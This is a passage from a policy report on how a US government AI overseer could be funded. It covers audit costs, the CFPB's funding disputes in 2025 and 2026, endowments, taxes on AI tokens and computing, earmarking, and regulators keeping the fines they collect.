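A government that relies on private auditors still has to decide who may audit, read the reports, and act when a developer ignores them. It also needs evaluators of its own to repeat some of the tests, since it can't otherwise tell a careful auditor from a careless one. Some tests can't easily go to a private firm. Testing whether a model gives away nuclear weapons secrets, for example, requires people who are allowed to know the secrets.

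The estimate of about $110 million a year for a full overseer can be used to roughly gauge what the government would still have to fund. If private auditors did most of the evaluation and the government repeated a fifth of it, as the colleges did in Gujarat, the government would need 20 evaluators instead of 100 but about as many lawyers and inspectors as a full overseer.

| Item | Full overseer | Overseer that repeats a fifth of the tests |
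|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | $17 million | $3.4 million |
| Other staff | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| AI agents for the evaluators | $60 million | $12 million |
| Computing for the tests | $10 million | $2 million |
| Secure rooms and computers | $5 million | $5 million |
| Outside specialists and legal disputes | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | About $110 million | About $41 million |

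On these figures, private audits would cut the public budget by about $70 million. The remaining $41 million is four times what Congress allowed CAISSI in 2026. A levy on developers could fund it, just as listed companies fund the PCAOB.

The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money, and its fee covers only registration, so the Under Secretary's office would compete with the rest of the Commerce Department for yearly funding. The office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would then have to vet every organisation that wanted a licence.

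A shortage of money at the Under Secretary's office could stop the private system too. The largest developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the office lacked the staff to license any, the requirement would never take effect.

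## Funding protected from yearly budget decisions

The audits in the FRONTIER Act depend on a public office that would have to ask Congress for money every year. To protect such an office from a bad budget year or a hostile majority, legislators can try to fund it outside the yearly budget vote. They can order another public body to pay it, give it an endowment, reserve part of a tax for it, or let it keep the fines it collects. Each of these methods also makes it harder for elected representatives to correct the regulator.

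### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress designed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, to operate without a yearly appropriation. Each quarter the director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The law originally capped transfers at 12 percent of the Reserve's 2009 expenses. The cap rose each year with the pay of state and local government workers and had reached $785 million by fiscal 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025), the bureau can keep what it doesn't spend, and the statute bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers.

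Taxpayers still bear the cost, because the Federal Reserve normally hands its profits to the Treasury and has less to hand over after funding the bureau. But it earns most of its money from bonds, so a fall in taxes on wages wouldn't reduce the bureau's income.

A trade group for payday lenders argued that this arrangement took away Congress's constitutional power over spending. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this, 7 to 2. It held that a law that identifies a source of public money and a purpose for it is an appropriation, even if Congress never votes on the amount again. Congress could therefore give an AI regulator the same kind of funding.

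Congress then changed the law. In July 2025 it lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which cut the limit for fiscal 2025 from $823 million to $446 million. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Budget bill would cut CFPB funding* (2025), the House's first version would have set the limit at $249 million. That was about a third of what the bureau had committed the year before.

Republicans made the cut in a budget reconciliation bill, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. Such bills need only a simple majority there and can change permanent spending, but not yearly appropriations, which normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Because the bureau was exempt from the yearly vote, one party could cut its funding alone.

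### The dispute over earnings

The bureau's acting director had stopped requesting money by the time Congress lowered the cap. President Trump had appointed his budget director, Russell Vought, to the post in February 2025. Vought called the bureau's savings excessive and used them to run it. The savings fell from $350 million in April to $115 million at the end of September.

In November the Justice Department advised that the bureau couldn't lawfully request more money from the Federal Reserve. The Reserve had been losing money since fiscal 2023, mainly because it was paying banks more interest than it earned on its bonds. The department interpreted "earnings" as profits, and concluded that without profits the Reserve had nothing to transfer. The bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026.

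Lawyers disagree about what the word means. *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026), a post on the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog Consumer Finance Monitor, defends the Justice Department's reading and argues that the alternative raises a constitutional problem. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, replies that under the department's reading the bureau would lose its income whenever the Reserve had a bad year, which tends to happen in economic upheavals, when consumers most need protection.

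Courts have so far sided with the bureau's defenders. On December 30, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson held that "earnings" means revenue, which the Reserve has even when it makes a loss. Judge Davila reached the same conclusion in a case that three community groups brought, and the bureau appealed in May, according to Ballard Spahr's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026). In September 2026 a federal court in Oregon held that refusing to request money was unlawful and violated the separation of powers. A coalition of state attorneys general brought that case, and the government can still appeal, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*.

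The bureau has money again, though much less than it could have. For fiscal 2026, Vought requested nothing in the first quarter, then $145 million, $75.8 million and $51.7 million in the next three. The $272.5 million total is 58 percent of that year's cap and 37 percent of what his predecessor requested for 2024. In July, Vought told the Reserve's chairman that he had set the fourth-quarter figure only to comply with a court order and that the bureau could do its job with much less (Vought, 2026, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*). A month earlier, an appeals court had blocked the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

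Both parties now want to rewrite the funding law. A Republican bill would end the transfers, put the bureau under yearly appropriations, and abolish the fund that lets it carry money forward, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026). All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill that would restore the bureau's funding and protect it from cuts, according to Berry's *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (2026). The Republican bill lapses in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, and President Trump could veto the Democratic one. If the Democratic bill became law, a later majority could remove the protection just as easily, because no Congress can stop the next one from repealing its laws.

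### What the statute did protect

The statute still helped because it required the director to request money, so the staff union, community groups and states could ask a judge to enforce that duty. Nobody could bring such a case for CAISI, because no law requires anyone to fund it. But the lawsuits took most of a year, and a regulator that stops work for that long loses staff and unfinished cases.

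Congress could write a stronger version for an AI regulator. It could set a dollar amount, so that nobody could argue about earnings, and order the Treasury to pay it every quarter without waiting for the director to ask. That would have prevented most of the 2025 dispute, though a director could still have left the money unspent.

Critics of the CFPB's funding have a serious point about democracy. *Congressional Republicans Put Forth Meaningful CFPB Reforms*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports yearly appropriations because the bureau now spends without the oversight they bring. Legislators can check the bureau only through hearings, audits, the Senate's vote on a new director, and the slow process of changing the law.

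When Congress gave up control of the bureau's funding, that control went to whoever the president had put in charge, not to independent experts. In 2018 an earlier acting director, Mick Mulvaney, also requested nothing for a quarter. The bureau's requests then rose under later directors and collapsed under Vought. Unless an agency's leadership is also protected, for example by a board whose members serve staggered terms, protecting its funding mostly transfers power from Congress to the White House. A regulator that could order a popular AI model off the market would have a lot of power, and voters would reasonably want some way to change its course.

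### An endowment

An endowment is money that a regulator invests so it can pay its costs from the return. To spend $100 million a year at a 4 percent return, a regulator needs an endowment of $2.5 billion ($100 million / 0.04). That endowment is less than 0.05 percent of one year's federal revenue.

But this endowment pays the same $100 million a year forever, while salaries and prices rise. If spending has to grow by *g* a year and the fund earns *r*, the endowment must equal the first year's spending divided by (*r* − *g*).

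| What the fund has to provide, at a 4 percent return | Size of the fund |
|---|---|
| $100 million a year for 10 years, then nothing | $0.8 billion |
| $100 million a year for 20 years, then nothing | $1.4 billion |
| $100 million a year forever | $2.5 billion |
| $100 million a year forever, rising by 2 percent a year | $5 billion |
| $100 million a year forever, rising by 3 percent a year | $10 billion |

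No endowment is large enough to cover costs indefinitely if they grow as fast as its rate of return. An AI regulator's computing costs could grow much faster than that for a few years, so an endowment is better suited to paying for its staff and buildings than for its use of AI agents.

An endowment wouldn't save the government money. If the Treasury borrowed the $2.5 billion at 4 percent, it would pay $100 million a year in interest, the same amount it would have spent on an appropriation. The difference is political, because the Treasury pays interest under permanent law and legislators looking for savings in a bad year couldn't cut it from the annual budget.

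They would find a large fund, though. The CFPB had a smaller reserve, and its own acting director spent most of it within months. The House's 2025 bill would also have made the bureau give part of its unspent balance to the Treasury. A $2.5 billion fund would be more tempting, especially if wage tax revenue had fallen short.

Putting the money in an independent trust makes it harder for the government to take. In 1998 Britain endowed Nesta, a public body that supports innovation, with about £250 million from the National Lottery. The government that came to power in 2010 abolished or merged many public bodies, but it turned Nesta into an independent charity in 2012, and a trust kept the endowment. A charity can study AI models, but it can't fine a company or inspect its offices. An endowment in a trust would therefore suit a research institute that tests models with developers' consent much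 better than a regulator that gives orders.

An endowment also gives up the most accountability. A legislature that regrets a transfer can lower it the next year, but it has little leverage once it has paid over an endowment. A fund that lasts ten or twenty years is a reasonable middle course, because a later legislature would have to decide whether the institute deserved another. That decision would need to come well before the money ran out, or the institute would face the same pressure the FDA faces before each renewal of its fees.

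### Taxes on AI

Legislators could also reserve part of a new tax on AI for oversight. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sets out options from water fees for data centres to public ownership of AI companies. Ramzanali notes that AI now adds little to the tax base, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

Korinek and Lockwood judge such taxes mainly by whether they fall on people who use AI for themselves or on businesses that use it to make something else. Suppose a business can translate a document with AI for $100 or by a slower method for $105. A 10 percent tax raises the price of the AI to $110, so the business picks the slower method. The translation then uses $5 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing. Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on consumer uses, such as a chatbot subscription, because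 these don't push producers into worse methods. A commentator quoted on TaxProf Blog gives the example of taxing ChatGPT when it writes a love letter but not when it writes an advertising campaign.

| Instrument | What it really taxes | Korinek and Lockwood's view while people still do most of the consuming |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens | Consumption, if only final users pay | Suitable, with an exemption for businesses |
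| Tax on digital services or on services that robots provide | Consumption | Suitable, through a value-added or sales tax |
| Tax on computing power | Capital | Discourages investment, so a second choice |
| Tax on owning robots | Capital | Discourages investment, so a second choice |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Nothing, since the government is an owner | Needn't discourage investment, and income probably rises with AI |

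In their later stage, when AI systems own most of the capital and use much of the output themselves, taxes on computing power and robots become more important. They also accept one reason to tax worker-replacing AI earlier, which is to push companies to invent tools that help workers instead. That reason weakens once wages have lost most of their value.

The business exemption would give up a lot of revenue, because companies buy much of the AI that developers sell, but this hardly matters for oversight, which needs far less money. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. On sales of $50 billion, that would raise $1.5 billion, more than 13 times the cost of the $110 million overseer. Even if nine tenths of those sales were exempt because the buyers were businesses, the tax on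 this one company would more than cover the overseer's cost.

### What legislators proposed

By the middle of 2026, taxing AI had become a common proposal, especially among Democrats. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter. Four other members of Congress produced plans:

- Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax tokens. The money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
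- Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax "computational processing".
- Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres to help the workers and communities they affect.
- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares, and put the shares in a public fund (PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026)). The fund would pay Americans directly or spend the money as Congress decided, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

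Casar, Wyden and Sanders would all spend the revenue from their proposed taxes on things other than oversight. If one of these taxes passed, an AI regulator would have to compete for a share with child care and cash payments, which far more voters support. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, criticize lawmakers for choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. Paying for oversight is at least a clear purpose, but it requires too little money to justify a tax on this scale by itself, and an ordinary levy on developers would cover it.

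The taxes are also hard to define. An economist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks how anyone would identify one token when software can divide and rearrange data endlessly. Kelly's bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which the tax columnist Leahey (2026) finds odd. Under that definition, a one-megabyte picture counts as 100 units and a 1,700-word essay as one, regardless of how much computing each took.

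A fixed charge per token would also take a growing share of the price, because prices fall so quickly. A tax of 10 cents on a million tokens that sell for $10 is 1 percent. If the price fell tenfold, the same 10 cents would be 10 percent, and after another tenfold fall, 100 percent. A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids this.

Opponents think special taxes on AI are unnecessary. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, recommends broader consumption taxes whatever happens with AI. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power could slow innovation. These are good objections to replacing lost wage taxes with a narrow tax on one technology, but they are much weaker against a charge of a few hundredths of a percent that pays for a regulator.

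### What earmarking does to a regulator

Supporters of earmarking can point to public opinion. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and big technology companies, and voters may accept a tax more readily if they know what it pays for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that taxes on AI should do more than correct the harms AI causes. This makes practical sense because a tax meant to discourage a harmful activity raises less money the better it works, so a regulator that depended on it would lose income as the policy succeeded.

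The opposite and more serious danger is that a regulator funded by a fixed share of a tax on AI gains money when people buy more AI and loses money when it delays a popular model. American states got into this position with tobacco. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states and agreed to pay the states yearly amounts that depend partly on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a judgment, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment. Attorneys general from more than thirty of the states that had sued the industry asked for a smaller bond.

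Public stakes create the same conflict more directly. Suppose the $2.5 billion endowment consisted of shares in frontier developers, and the regulator issued an order that cut their price by 10 percent. The endowment would lose $250 million, or two and a half years' budget. If the shares paid no dividends, the regulator would also have to sell some every year to pay its staff. The government could avoid both problems by holding the stakes elsewhere and giving the regulator only bonds. Selling a quarter of one percent of a company worth $1 trillion would raise the $2.5 billion needed to buy them.

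Getting the stake is harder. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a surprise tax on existing wealth does little damage because the investments have already been made. But investors who had just lost half a company would expect more such taxes and might stop investing. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider these taxes impractical and prefer that governments buy stakes with ordinary tax revenue. They also mention windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits, but a regulator shouldn't rely on a promise by the companies it oversees.

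Earmarked money may add less than its full amount to a regulator's budget, because legislators can cut the regulator's other funding. If a regulator receives a $110 million earmark and legislators eliminate its $60 million appropriation, its budget grows by only $50 million. Earmarked revenue can also stop matching the cost of the work it funds. The federal fuel tax that pays for American highways has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and since 2008 Congress has repeatedly used general revenue to cover shortfalls in the highway fund.

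Capping the regulator's share of the tax removes most of its financial interest in the industry's growth. If the tax raised $1.5 billion, and the regulator received the first $110 million while the Treasury kept the rest, AI revenue would have to fall by more than 90 percent before the regulator's funding fell. Legislators could review the $110 million every few years, which would give them a say without a yearly vote. The arrangement would then be very close to an automatic transfer, and a later majority could cut it in the same way.

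### Keeping the fines

Fines are an appealing source of money for a regulator because neither taxpayers nor law-abiding companies pay them. They can also be very large. In fiscal 2023 Wells Fargo paid the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a $1.7 billion penalty, according to the Congressional Research Service, more than twice what the bureau requested for all its work the following year.

That money goes into a separate Civil Penalty Fund, which the bureau can't spend on salaries. The fund first compensates victims, including victims of other companies, and can then pay for consumer education. Republicans want the Treasury to get whatever remains after direct victims are paid, a change already in the July draft of their bill (Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee requests comment on draft CFPB reform bill* (2026)).

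There are good reasons not to pay a regulator's staff from the fines it collects. An agency funded by fines depends on companies continuing to break the law, and it earns more from an easy case against a company that will settle than from a hard one that matters more. The Justice Department found a similar problem in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2015. The city expected fines and fees to supply almost a quarter of its general revenue that year, and its police had concentrated on writing tickets at the expense of public safety.

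Fines would also give an AI regulator very uneven income. The EU AI Office can seek up to $1.5 billion from a company with sales of $50 billion, enough to run the $110 million-a-year overseer for more than 13 years. New York's attorney general can seek at most $3 million for a repeated violation, so the state would need at least 37 such penalties a year to raise that amount. A regulator that relied on fines would depend on winning one case if penalties were large, and would have to look for small offences if they were small.

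Companies would also use the arrangement against the regulator in court. In 1927 the Supreme Court threw out a conviction by an Ohio mayor who was paid only when he convicted people. In 1980 it allowed the Labor Department to use child labor penalties to cover its enforcement costs, partly because the officials acted more like prosecutors than judges and the penalties came to less than 1 percent of the agency's budget. An AI regulator that got most of its income from fines would have a much weaker defence.

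Using fines only to pay for court cases is easier to justify. The regulator could keep them in a reserve limited to perhaps two years' legal costs and send the rest to the Treasury. It would then have money to defend a large fine in court against a rich developer, but it would receive no money from further fines once the reserve was full.
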